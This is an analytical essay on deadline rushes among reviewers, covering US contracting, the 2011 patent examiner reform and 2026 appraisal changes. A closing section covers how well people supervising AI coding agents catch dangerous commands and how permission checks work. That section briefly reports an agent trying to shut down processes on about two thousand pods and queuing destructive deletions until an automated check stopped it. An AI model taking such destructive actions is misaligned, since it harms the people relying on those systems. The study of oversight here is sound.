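- Different kinds of project. Adjusting for each project's phase and purpose made the gap slightly larger, not smaller. But these are broad categories, and two projects in the same one can differ greatly in difficulty.
- Weaker staff who also finish late. The gap was about the same size when they compared projects from the same contracting office, which they could do for about two-fifths of the sample. An office has around four contracting staff, so this is close to comparing people with themselves, but not quite.
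- Prejudice against late projects. An information officer who remembered the September rush might mark a project down for that reason alone. Yet the gap was similar whether the officer had been at the agency for more than three years or less.

The wider contract data contain more direct signs of hurry. In the last week, the share of spending on competitive contracts that attracted only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points from 20%, perhaps because companies had less time to bid. Officials also relied less on contracts that repay a supplier's costs, which often need extra layers of approval, and slightly more on contracts that pay by the hour, which suit a buyer who has no time to specify exactly what she wants.

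Liebman and Mahoney say they can't tell how much of the fall in quality comes from time pressure and how much from low-priority projects. The ratings give some reason to think time pressure is the better explanation. The information officers judged whether a project was likely to achieve its goals, based on factors such as its staff, its requirements and the supervision of its contractors. They did not have to judge whether the goals were worth the money. A pointless but well-run project could therefore score highly, so the ratings would mostly not capture the effect of funding low-priority projects. Such projects may still account for a large part of the waste, and letting agencies carry money over would address that part most directly.

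Late budgets could provide another test. Congress usually approves spending after the fiscal year has begun, which leaves agencies fewer weeks to plan purchases. A ten-week delay raised the last week's share of spending by about one percentage point. If rushing makes late decisions worse, last-week projects should be worse in years when the budget came late.

### What a manager should do about a bad last day

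If a manager sees the 15% error rate and orders both reviewers to spread their work evenly, only the second will make fewer mistakes. The first reviewer's mistakes will move to other days, and the manager may think she has solved the problem because the last day's error rate has fallen.

The first reviewer needs help with her hard cases, such as more time for each or a second reader. If this cut her error rate on them from 25% to 15%, she would make seven mistakes in total. A loan officer who lowers her standard already knows which loans are risky, so extra time won't help her much, but a penalty for bad loans or a colleague's check on marginal approvals might.

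To find out whether late decisions are worse because they are rushed or because hard cases are left to last, a manager could have someone rate each case's difficulty when it arrives, before anyone knows when a reviewer will decide it. Comparing early and late decisions on cases with the same rating would then reveal most of the effect of leaving hard cases to last, if the ratings are good.

She could also randomly choose which 40 of each reviewer's 100 cases wait until the last day. The rush would be as large as before, but the hard cases would no longer collect on that day. The error rate would then be about 9% every day if sorting was the whole problem, but still about 15% on the last day if hurry was the problem. With ten reviewers, one quota period would give her about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Somebody would have to recheck all 1,000 decisions, preferably without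 seeing their dates.

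## What has been shown to remove the rush?

In 2011 the US patent office kept its two-week quota but began rewarding examiners for each day they saved. This roughly halved the share of first actions that senior examiners submitted on the last day of the quota period. Nobody has tested another remedy on a similar scale.

### The 2011 reform

Before the reform, an examiner whose quota period ended on 12 April lost nothing by submitting a first action on the 12th instead of the 1st. From about April 2011, every day of delay counted against her because the office based 20% of her appraisal score on the average number of days she took to process her work. If she hit certain targets, she also earned a quarterly bonus of 0.25–0.75% of her salary, plus another 0.5–1% if she hit them for four quarters. Assuming these are shares of annual pay, an examiner on $120,000 could earn up to $4,800 extra a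 year.

Frakes and Wasserman call this a continuous incentive, meaning a reward that changes with every day a case waits, so no single date matters. The patent office's version was only partly continuous, because the bonus still came in steps. It was also fairly flexible because it used an average, so an examiner could take longer over one application and make up the time on others.

The simple model of a procrastinating reviewer suggests why a modest daily reward might work. She has 100 cases, ten days and a present-bias factor β of 0.5. Suppose each case now costs her w units for every day it waits. She feels this cost later, so she shrinks it by β like any other future cost. With R cases and k days left, she does

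x = β[R + wk(k − 1)/2] / (k − 1 + β)

cases today. If w is zero, this is the earlier formula, and she does 28 cases on the last day. If w is 2, she does 10 on the first day, slows to about 8 in the middle of the period, and does 19 on the last day. Her total effort falls from 721 units to 544, not far above the minimum of 500. The daily cost is fairly small, since a tenth case in one day takes her about ten units of effort.

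The same reward distorts the work of a reviewer who doesn't procrastinate (β = 1). She would do 19 cases on the first day, 17 on the second and only one on the last, and her total effort would rise from 500 to 665. In a real office she would probably start new cases instead of idling at the end. Even so, a daily reward large enough to stop heavy procrastination may put needless pressure on everyone else.

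### What happened to senior examiners

Frakes and Wasserman found that senior (GS-14) examiners submitted 41.5% of their first actions on the last day of the quota period in 2008–2010 and 21.4% in 2012–2014. Most of the drop came in May and June 2011, within weeks of the new system's start.

After the reform, the excess mass fell from about 3.2 to 1.1, so the rush shrank but did not disappear. In the chart NBER published with its summary, the fortnightly spikes are smaller but still easy to see.

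The differences between last-day decisions and others shrank much more.

| Senior examiners' first actions | Last day, 2008–2010 | Other days, 2008–2010 | Last day, 2012–2014 | Other days, 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed at the first action | 5.0% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Allowed in the end | 73.8% | 78.2% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Days from first action to outcome | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
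| Errors, judged by European decisions | 32.8% | 31.9% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

Before the reform, the share of applications allowed at the first action fell almost steadily through the two-week period, then dropped sharply on the last day. After the reform, it varied by only 0.2 percentage points from day to day.

The raw allowance figures don't quite show that the reform ended shotgun rejections. They suggest that the old gap between the last day and other days arose more because examiners saved doubtful applications for the last day than because they rushed. If haste had caused the whole gap, and examiners had then stopped rushing, the last-day allowance rate should have risen to about 23%, the old rate for other days. If examiners had only been saving doubtful applications for the last day, the two rates should have met at the old overall average of 15.8%. They met at about 18%, only a third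 of the way from 15.8% to 23.4%.

Frakes and Wasserman think sorting played only a small part, because adjusting for the number and length of an application's claims hardly changes the pattern. But those features measure how much an examiner has to read, not how doubtful the application is. Allowance rates may also have changed for other reasons between the two periods, so the one-third figure is very rough.

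The time figures suggest haste more than reordering. If examiners had only changed the order of their cases, the average time from first action to outcome should have stayed at 286 days. It fell to 245 days, less than even the non-last-day cases had taken before the reform. However, examinations might have become quicker without it.

### Comparing senior and junior examiners

To deal with this problem, Frakes and Wasserman compared senior examiners with those at grade GS-11 and below. Because junior examiners must wait for a supervisor's approval, they have less control over the date, and the reform should have changed their behaviour less. The comparison is

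effect = (change among seniors) − (change among juniors)

and anything that affects both groups equally drops out. They left out the grades in between, because the reform also changed how those examiners got credit for finishing on time.

Junior examiners' last-day share was 10 percentage points higher than seniors' before the reform and 16 points higher afterwards. That implies the share fell by about 14 points among juniors and 20 among seniors. Comparing the two groups captures only the 6-point difference between those falls, so this method can show the direction of an effect on examination time or accuracy, but not its full size.

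After the reform, total examination time fell more for senior examiners than for juniors, and the seniors' share of immediate allowances rose relative to the juniors'. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011. The analysis controls for each examiner's experience and field of technology, and assumes that supervisors kept approving junior examiners' work at the same speed. Slower approvals would have made the juniors' response look weaker than it was.

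A further test compared senior examiners in different fields. Examination times fell the most and immediate allowances rose the most in fields where, before 2011, examiners had left the most work to the last day. One would expect this pattern if the smaller rush caused the improvement.

Frakes and Wasserman found no sign that the reform made decisions less accurate. They counted an error whenever the US office granted a patent that the European office refused, or refused one that the European office allowed. The gap in errors between senior and junior examiners did not change after the reform.

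This result is reassuring, but it is fairly weak evidence. On this measure about three in ten decisions count as errors, many of which must be honest disagreements between two offices. The measure also showed almost no difference between last-day and other decisions when the rush was at its worst. Frakes and Wasserman attribute this to examiners correcting hasty rejections in later rounds. But a measure that barely registers the rush might also miss a small loss of quality from constant time pressure.

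The new pressure does not appear to have driven people away, since the number of active senior examiners did not fall relative to the number of juniors, although some may have stayed despite being unhappy.

### How far the result can be trusted

At nearly the same time, in October 2010, the office told its central quality reviewers to look specifically at examiners' searches and first actions, which could also have discouraged hasty work. Frakes and Wasserman give good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. Managers may not use these reviews in anyone's appraisal. The last-day share also fell when the office introduced the new timeliness scores, more than six months after the change to the reviews, and it fell most among the examiners with the most control over their dates. The new rules on counts are an even weaker explanation, since the last-day share was still at least 40% in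 2010.

The evidence comes from one reform in one office. Examiners got a new appraisal score and a new bonus at the same time, so nobody knows whether the bonus was necessary. The reform may also have had less effect on the quarterly rush, which Steckler found was bigger in 2012 than in 2007.

Other offices may find it harder to copy. Police officers on patrol, for example, have no queue of cases, so they could not be rewarded for reducing waiting times.

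Scoring reviewers on the average age of the cases they finish can also encourage them to neglect old cases, because finishing a very old case hurts their score. The patent office now requires examiners to take up their oldest case every two weeks, which should limit this neglect.

### The 2026 appraisal plan

The office had raised the weight of timeliness to 30% by fiscal 2025, then cut it to 10% for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The table gives the main changes from the patent office's presentation *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025).

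| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of timeliness | 30% | 10% |
| Weight of production | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality | 30% | 40% |
| Lowest "fully successful" score for production and timeliness | 95% | 100% |
| In-depth checks by supervisors, per examiner per quarter | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Senior examiners' first actions that a supervisor checks before mailing | A sample at most | All |

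Timeliness used to count as much as production in the appraisal, but now counts a quarter as much. Examiners at the top grade, GS-15, must also produce about 7% more than before in the same time.

Based on the 2011 results, the rush should grow again. The last-day share was 41.5% when timeliness had no weight and 21.4% when its weight was 20%. If the share changes linearly with the weight, a crude guess is that a weight of 10% would put it at about 31%. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the share also depends on whether the bonus continues.

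The higher passing standard should add to the pressure. An examiner who finished at 97% of her production goal was rated fully successful in fiscal 2025 but would now be rated "marginal," so she has a strong reason to earn a few more counts before the period ends.

The new supervisor checks could reduce the rush or make it worse. Examiners rushed more when they moved out of their supervisors' sight, so closer checking might slow them down and might also deter shotgun rejections. But supervisors have already complained that deadline pressure leaves too little time to review junior examiners' work, and they now have to check the seniors' first actions as well. If senior examiners get credit only after the check, they will be more like juniors, whose last-day share has always been higher. The recorded dates could then cluster more near the deadline even if the examiners don't change their pace.

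Supervisors check all of an application's independent claims, which stand on their own, but they check dependent claims, which build on others, only if the examiner has marked them as allowable. An examiner who rejects a doubtful dependent claim therefore avoids a check on it, which slightly strengthens a hurried examiner's existing reason to reject.

The office kept one direct rule against leaving work to the end of the quarter. In fiscal 2025, it expected examiners to submit work throughout the quarter in line with their examining hours. The new plan shortens this to "submitting work regularly," one of seven activities that together make up 10% of the score.

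### What has happened since

Nobody seems to have published a last-day share for fiscal 2026, so the prediction is untested. The available figures cover the backlog and the length of examinations.

The USPTO said in April 2026 that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners had issued more first actions in a fiscal year than it had received new applications (IPO, *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction*, 2026). The backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11% over the same period (GAO, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, November 2026).

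A bigger rush could lengthen waits, since hasty first rejections lead to extra rounds, but so could the office's campaign to clear its oldest applications. When examiners finish a three-year-old application, they raise the average wait for everything finished that month, however well they handled it.

Requests for continued examination have also risen sharply. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes this partly to the shrinking backlog, which is plausible because more first actions will lead to more final rejections and so to more requests. If requests rose much faster than first actions, that would be better evidence that first actions were getting worse.

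Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*, reported that some examiners expected quality to slip. A year later, examiners and others told GAO much the same. They blamed the higher workload and reduced training, and said these could also keep driving people out. In the year to August 2026, 7.6% of examiners left, compared with 2.9% in fiscal 2020. The effects of a worse rush would be hard to separate from the effects of these changes, especially since the office has also expanded its use of AI search tools.

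The office changed its appraisals in fiscal 2021 to put more emphasis on quality, but GAO found that it did not evaluate whether quality improved. The office might therefore not find out by itself what removes the rush.

### Shorter quota periods

The most obvious alternative is to shorten the quota period. *The Effects of Quota Frequency* (Chung, Narayandas and Chang, 2020) reports a field experiment at a Swedish retailer that replaced salespeople's monthly quotas with daily ones. Weaker salespeople sold more, apparently because they no longer gave up partway through a bad month, but stronger ones shifted towards cheaper products. Similarly, a reviewer on a daily quota has good reason to pick small cases when cases vary in size.

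The only evidence on reviewers themselves is a simulation of one-week quotas by Nakajima and colleagues. It predicted that poor first reviews would fall by 30% overall, but by only 17% among the least present-biased fifth of examiners. Better reviews would also cut an average of 6.6 days from the patent extensions caused by the office's delays. Nakajima and colleagues estimate that for a drug with US sales of $1 billion a year, cheaper copies arriving 6.6 days earlier would save buyers about $12 million.

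The simulation assumes that the model is right about why examiners do poor work. It also resets the reward so that an examiner without present bias would still put in a full week, but a real office might misjudge that reward. Some examiners in the data did slightly better work in fortnights shortened by a holiday, which the model can't explain.

The main drawback of a weekly quota is that it gives examiners less flexibility. Patent examiners spend about 77% of their working time on examination, or roughly 31 hours of a 40-hour week. In the slowest fields, the USPTO allows about 35 hours for one application, so a weekly quota would be less than one complete application. An examiner with a difficult application could miss her target without doing anything wrong. A day's illness would take up a fifth of her quota period instead of a tenth.

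### Reminders

*Fighting Procrastination in the Workplace* (Cadena, Schoar and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with loan officers at a Colombian bank, who tended to leave their work until late in the month. When the officers received reminders and small prizes for meeting goals earlier, they spread their work more evenly and reported less stress.

This is better evidence than a simulation, because real workers changed what they did. But the officers received the reminders and prizes together, so it's hard to say how much effect reminders alone would have. Lending also differs from deciding patents or benefit claims, where the reviewer usually has a queue of cases waiting.

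Reminders cost little and leave reviewers free to plan their own time. They should help people who forget or put things off, but would do much less to influence a reviewer who has already met her target and so is holding cases for next month.

### Carrying a surplus forward

Letting agencies keep unspent money can reduce the September spending rush. Liebman and Mahoney studied the Department of Justice, which has special authority to carry some unspent money forward for technology. It had only a small year-end spike in technology spending, and its one major technology contract from the last week of the fiscal year scored well above average. A single contract is weak evidence about quality, and the department may differ from others in more ways than its budget rules. Letting agencies keep money also means Congress gives up some control over when they spend it.

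An office could do something similar with decisions by letting a disability judge who has passed her goal count further cases toward next year's 500. She could then sign those cases now instead of holding them, and the claimants would get their answers sooner.

Letting reviewers carry a surplus into the next period would remove a reason for holding work over, but it wouldn't stop procrastination, because a reviewer who puts off work has no surplus to carry. A reviewer with a large surplus could also do little for weeks, making it harder for a manager to tell whether she was ahead or had stopped working.

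### Staggered dates and caps

Staggering means giving reviewers different deadlines. Suppose ten reviewers each have 100 cases and leave about 28 of them to the last day. With a shared deadline, their supervisor receives about 53 cases on the first day and 284 on the last. If their periods end on ten different working days, she receives 100 every day.

Staggering the deadlines protects only the quality of the supervisor's checks, because the reviewers still rush as much as before. The drug approvals provide some evidence of this. Each application has its own deadline, so the deadlines are spread through the year, but approvals still cluster just before them. Staggering also makes it harder to compare reviewers or to publish one figure for the whole office. Nobody seems to have tested staggering directly.

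A cap would limit how many decisions a reviewer or office could issue in a day or month. Cohen and colleagues suggested one for drug approvals at the end of the year, but it too is untested. In the simple model, suppose the procrastinating reviewer may do at most 15 cases a day. After five days of working as usual, she has about 70 cases left. She has to do ten on day six to finish on time, and then 15 on each of the last four days, so the cap spreads the rush over four days instead of one.

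| Arrangement for 100 cases in ten days | Cases on the busiest day | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week quota | 28 | 721 |
| Two one-week quotas | 20 | 645 |
| Two-week quota, at most 15 cases a day | 15 | 590 |
| Two-week quota, with a cost of 2 units per case per day | 19 | 544 |
| Even pace | 10 | 500 |

The order of these results depends on the sizes chosen for the cap and the daily cost, and the model leaves out illness and difficult cases. In practice, a reviewer might not notice the problem on day six and would then reach the deadline with cases she wasn't allowed to decide. A cap on December drug approvals could likewise leave patients waiting until January for a drug reviewers had already found safe. If the cap covered only approvals, it might also encourage reviewers to reject more applications in December.

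### Checking rushed decisions again

An office can also leave the rush in place and recheck the decisions made during it. This works whether late decisions are worse because of haste or because reviewers leave hard cases to last. The two reviewers in the previous section each got 15% of their 40 last-day decisions wrong. A checker who catches every error would need to look at about seven of those decisions to find a mistake. On other days, the checker would need to look at about 11 decisions by the hurried reviewer, or 20 by the reviewer who left hard cases to last.

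Rechecking last-day decisions makes sense only where they are worse than other decisions. At the patent office in 2012–2014, they looked almost the same, so a checker would have gained little by concentrating on them.

It also takes a lot of staff time, because somebody has to re-examine 40% of each reviewer's work in this example, and the people affected have to wait. The checker needs time after the deadline, because a supervisor who approves everything on the last day would be rushing too. Reviewers would also learn to submit their weakest work a day early, unless the office checked a smaller random sample from other days.

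The checks also have to be accurate. In 2025 GAO found that the patent office's supervisory quality reviews probably overstate how well examiners perform. If the new checks on senior examiners' first actions have the same weakness, supervisors could spend a lot of time on them and still miss hasty rejections.

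## What would periodic targets do to people who supervise many AI agents?

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who supervise AI agents rush before a deadline. Researchers have measured how often these supervisors approve agents' work, how closely they check it and, in a few cases, what they do when time is short. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development, where agents write code and run commands and a person decides what to accept.

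### What the supervisors do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and surveyed 115. Many supervise in more than one way. About 69% interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52% check the result when it finishes, and 40% let an agent run with little monitoring. About 51% set limits in advance, such as directories the agent can't touch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers start overseeing agents while still configuring them and planning the work.

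Approving individual actions used to be a large part of supervising AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users made dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approved 97% of them. In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default for its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

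That leaves people with fewer commands to approve and more finished work to judge. Business customers who adopted the check complete about 25% more pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody accepts by "merging" it.) One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. The company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and by morning its engineers have pull requests to review. *ParallelPilot* (2026) gave 16 developers an interface for tracking several agents. They ran more agents at once and finished more tasks, but some felt they knew the code less well.

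Anthropic's engineers may have gone furthest in supervising AI agents. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covers the company's October 2026 filing to go public. Anthropic reports that its engineers describe a shift towards higher-level work managing AI systems. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An engineer who spent more than an eighth of her time checking code in 2024 can't check eight times as much with the same care.

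### How much they catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

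The testers had no code of their own to protect, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its check outperforms people. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a bad sign for anyone who leaves many decisions to the last day, because they will make most of them late in a very long session.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). Catch rates depend heavily on the setting, so neither figure can be used directly in a forecast.

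Supervisors also review some decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's proposed plans, perhaps because they read carefully when decisions are few and each one matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar point with two imaginary systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. In the second, the person is approving out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless request.

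Salerno and colleagues' interviews offer the closest to direct evidence of a rush. One developer said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." They would test the result and ship it if it worked. Another said they often approve requests without much thought when hurrying to finish. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined all three causes, so the share who do it for lack of time is probably smaller.

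### Agents' code and people's code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. At first sight, this suggests that supervisors already accept agents' work without looking, in which case a deadline can do little extra damage.

More reassuringly, agents' pull requests went unreviewed less often than people's in projects that had both (29% against 35%). Other software did much of the reviewing, but by Duma and colleagues' counts a person helped review about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% between about May 2025 and February 2026.

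Two other studies show larger differences. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that developers merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that merged ones more often carry a "same user" flag, which apparently means the same account submitted and merged the change.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
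|---|---|---|
| No review, same projects (Duma and colleagues) | 29% | 35% |
| A person took part in the review, same projects | 30% | 31% |
| No review, February 2026 (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*) | About 12% | About 14% |
| Merged (*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*) | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| "Same user," among merged (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*) | 77.5% | 57.6% |

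Speed is harder to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible discussion or reviewer correction in 79% of 364 merged agent pull requests. A six-minute merge may mean that nobody read the code, or that a developer watched the agent write it and had already checked it. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

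Reviewers seem to relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Approvals rose from 27.9% of a person's earliest reviews to 42.4% of their latest, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of people's code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers began approving out of habit as their workload grew. They can't rule out that the agents improved, and reviewers who find less to correct write fewer comments.

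The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. If that reflects a growing backlog, these reviewers are in much the same position as patent examiners.

### Do supervisors work to periodic targets?

Many software teams work in sprints, fixed periods of a few weeks with a set of tasks to finish by the end. A sprint works like a quota period if managers count the tasks each person finishes.

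Some companies have also set dated targets for using AI. Meta wanted agents to support 55% of code changes in its central product teams in late 2025, according to People Matters, which cites Business Insider. In one division, it wanted 65% of engineers to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI tools in the first half of 2026. A team that is short of such a target in June has a reason to quickly produce a lot of AI-written code, which someone then has to review.

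Enthusiasm for these targets has cooled. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of staff AI use and that Meta, Uber and AT&T now cap such use. In October, Amazon warned its engineers against treating AI usage as a performance target, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Caps could also create a rush, because an engineer whose unused allowance expires each month has the same reason to launch agents in the last few days as a US agency has to sign contracts in late September.

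Code review often has a per-case deadline as well. Google's guidance is to give feedback within 24 working hours, according to *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022). Some companies also have code freezes, periods such as holidays when they accept no changes, which give everyone the same deadline. The Pragmatic Engineer lists a rush to get changes in before the freeze among the drawbacks.

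### What the sprint data show

People who write code hurry before deadlines. *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) found that student teams saved many more changes towards the end of a sprint than at the start. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) cites a study that found a similar surge in Linux and Chrome just before a new version entered its stabilisation period.

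The reviewers' rush may come after the deadline. *An Empirical Investigation of Pull Requests in Partially Distributed BizDevOps Teams* (2021) describes a team that worked in sprints and, after each sprint, sent its partners a large batch of pull requests, perhaps 64 at once. The partners already found reviewing dull, and these pull requests were longer than usual because they contained weeks of work. One developer feared an experienced colleague would quit over the reviewing.

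Mashari comes closest to a direct test, with data from 21-day sprints. How long a change took correlated only very weakly with the day of the sprint on which it opened or closed. This is weak evidence against a rush, because a correlation picks up steady trends and would mostly miss a spike on one day. Approvals could also double on the last day without changing the average time from opening to merging.

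*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merge times across "development quarters," and agents' pull requests merge faster in all of them. But these quarters appear to be phases of each project, so the comparison doesn't show how calendar deadlines affect merge times.

### An invented supervisor

We have no data on agent supervisors, so the best available guide is an example based on the evidence on other reviewers. All the numbers in the example are invented.

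A supervisor must review 500 agent outputs in ten working days of 480 minutes. She spends at most 9.6 minutes on each, and if an output has a defect, her chance of missing it is

miss = exp(−minutes/6)

If she spent one minute on an output, she would miss 85% of defects, and if she spent six minutes, she would miss 37%. At an even pace she reviews 50 outputs a day, spends 9.6 minutes on each and misses 20% of defects.

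If she has the same present bias as the procrastinating reviewer in the earlier examples (β = 0.5), she leaves 28% of the work to the last day.

| Day | Outputs | Minutes on each | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 234 | 9.6 | 20% |
| 8 | 53 | 9.0 | 22% |
| 9 | 71 | 6.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 142 | 3.4 | 57% |
| Whole period | 500 | | 33% |

If one output in ten has a defect, she lets through about 16 of the 50 defective outputs instead of ten, half of them on the last day. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice to review code no faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed she could read 32 lines in 9.6 minutes and 11 lines in 3.4 minutes.

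She has enough time in total, but she finishes the first seven days' reviews with about 19 hours to spare and can't use those hours on day ten. If she spent all her time on the outputs in front of her, which would mean 18 minutes each on the first day, she would still miss 28% over the period, because an extra minute helps much more on an output that would otherwise get three minutes than on one that already has ten.

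The size of the damage depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Missed at an even pace | Missed with the rush |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Present bias at the median estimate for patent examiners (β = 0.6) | 20% | 29% |
| Mild present bias (β = 0.8) | 20% | 23% |
| About 48% of the work on the last day, as at the patent office | 20% | 46% |
| Half as many outputs | 20% | 24% |
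| Twice as many outputs | 45% | 49% |
| Defects easier to spot: exp(−minutes/3) | 4% | 13% |
| Defects harder to spot: exp(−minutes/12) | 45% | 56% |
| She works 12 hours on the last day | 20% | 29% |
| Fatigue halves what she catches on the last day | 20% | 39% |
| She never spends more than a minute on anything | 85% | 85% |

The deadline does the most harm when a supervisor has roughly enough time and reviews carefully while she has it. If she has twice as many outputs to review, she misses 45% of defects even at a perfectly steady pace, which is more than she misses by rushing at the normal workload. A company with this problem should cut the workload before changing the deadlines. The problem may be common. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and a supervisor who has only half of each day for reviewing is as short of time as one with twice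 the outputs.

In the last row, the supervisor barely looks at the outputs, so 142 of them fit easily into a day and the deadline makes no difference. Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of dangerous commands, were close to this. Permission prompts probably resemble the last row, while plans and finished code, which people do send back, are more like the first.

### How agent supervisors differ from other reviewers

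Agents can fill the queue at any hour, so the supervisor doesn't need to start early in case work runs out later. A police officer looking for arrests might. The supervisor can also order more cases, which a patent examiner can't do. Suppose her target counts accepted outputs, and on the last day she launches agents to produce another 50. She then has 192 outputs to review at 2.5 minutes each, and misses 66% of that day's defects instead of the 57% she would have missed without the extra outputs.

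Reviewers can correct a hasty patent rejection in a second round, but an agent's action may take effect as soon as they approve it. In one of Anthropic's internal sessions, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check stopped it, but a hurried reviewer who approved those commands could not have corrected the mistake later.

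Mistakes in approving most code are easier to correct, because a team can usually reverse a merge and may test the change before customers get it. A rush to approve finished code is therefore more like the patent case than a rush to approve commands on live systems is. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help a supervisor who is short of time decide which actions to review most carefully.

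Blocking an agent may slow the supervisor's progress toward her own target. Unlike a patent examiner, a supervisor whose team has to finish a set of tasks gets no credit for sending one back. Approving is then the easier way to meet her target, as it seems to be for drug regulators. The "same user" figures make this more worrying, since the person who checks an agent's work is often the person who wants it finished.

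The pressure to approve work may be weaker than it seems, though, because an agent can often redo it within minutes, whereas a human colleague might need two days and might resent the request. And if the company counts reviews instead of acceptances, a hurried supervisor could send work back with a vague complaint, as examiners do.

Supervisors who share a deadline all rush at the same time. If one output in ten has a defect, ten supervisors like the one in the example let through about ten defects a day in total when they work at an even pace. With a shared deadline, they let through about 81 on the last day. The people who handle breakdowns then face about eight times the usual number of new faults, and second-line checkers are as overloaded as patent supervisors were on deadline Mondays. If the supervisors all use the same model, many of these defects may be of the same kind.

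Finally, the company can see much more of what its supervisors do. Software can log when a supervisor opens an output, how long she keeps it open and what she changes, and it can control when she receives the next one. The patent office had to rely on examiners' own reports of the hours they spent examining. But a log can't show whether a supervisor was paying attention while the output was open. The time a pull request waits may also mislead, since reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data took longer to respond while writing less.

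### Which remedies carry over

The same model can compare the timing remedies that other offices have used or considered.

| Arrangement for 500 outputs in ten days | Outputs on the busiest day | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week quota | 142 | 33% |
| Two one-week quotas | 102 | 31% |
| Two-week quota, at most 75 outputs a day | 75 | 29% |
| Two-week quota, with a modest cost for each day an output waits | 93 | 24% |
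| Even pace | 50 | 20% |

Weekly quotas help little, because the supervisor rushes on two Fridays instead of one. A penalty for waiting works best, as the patent office's 2011 reform would suggest. It works better than the cap, even though its busiest day is busier, because it gets her started on the first morning, whereas the cap leaves her with four hurried days.

Rewarding speed is riskier with agent supervisors than at the patent office. A supervisor can eliminate waiting times by approving every action without reading it, and it may be impossible to correct an action once it is approved. A company that scores supervisors on waiting time needs an independent check on what they approve.

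A limit on the queue might achieve much the same without a score. For example, agents could stop taking new tasks whenever 60 finished outputs are waiting, so a supervisor who puts off her reviews would have idle agents the same day. Patent offices can't do this because they can't stop inventors from filing applications. The limit would also stop anyone from having agents produce 50 extra outputs on the last afternoon of the period. But a supervisor could still review carelessly to get the agents working again.

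Software also makes it easy to stagger deadlines or share work. It could end each team's sprint on a different day, so that second-line checkers don't get every team's rush at once, or send a supervisor's overflow to a colleague with a quiet week. The colleague may know the code less well, so sharing suits routine outputs best.

Reminders are easy to add and already in use. Microsoft developed a system that reminds people about overdue pull requests, and *Nudge* (2020) describes it as moving work earlier without changing the amount. The paper assumes that review quality stays the same, but notes that people might feel pressured and rush, and leaves that question to future work.

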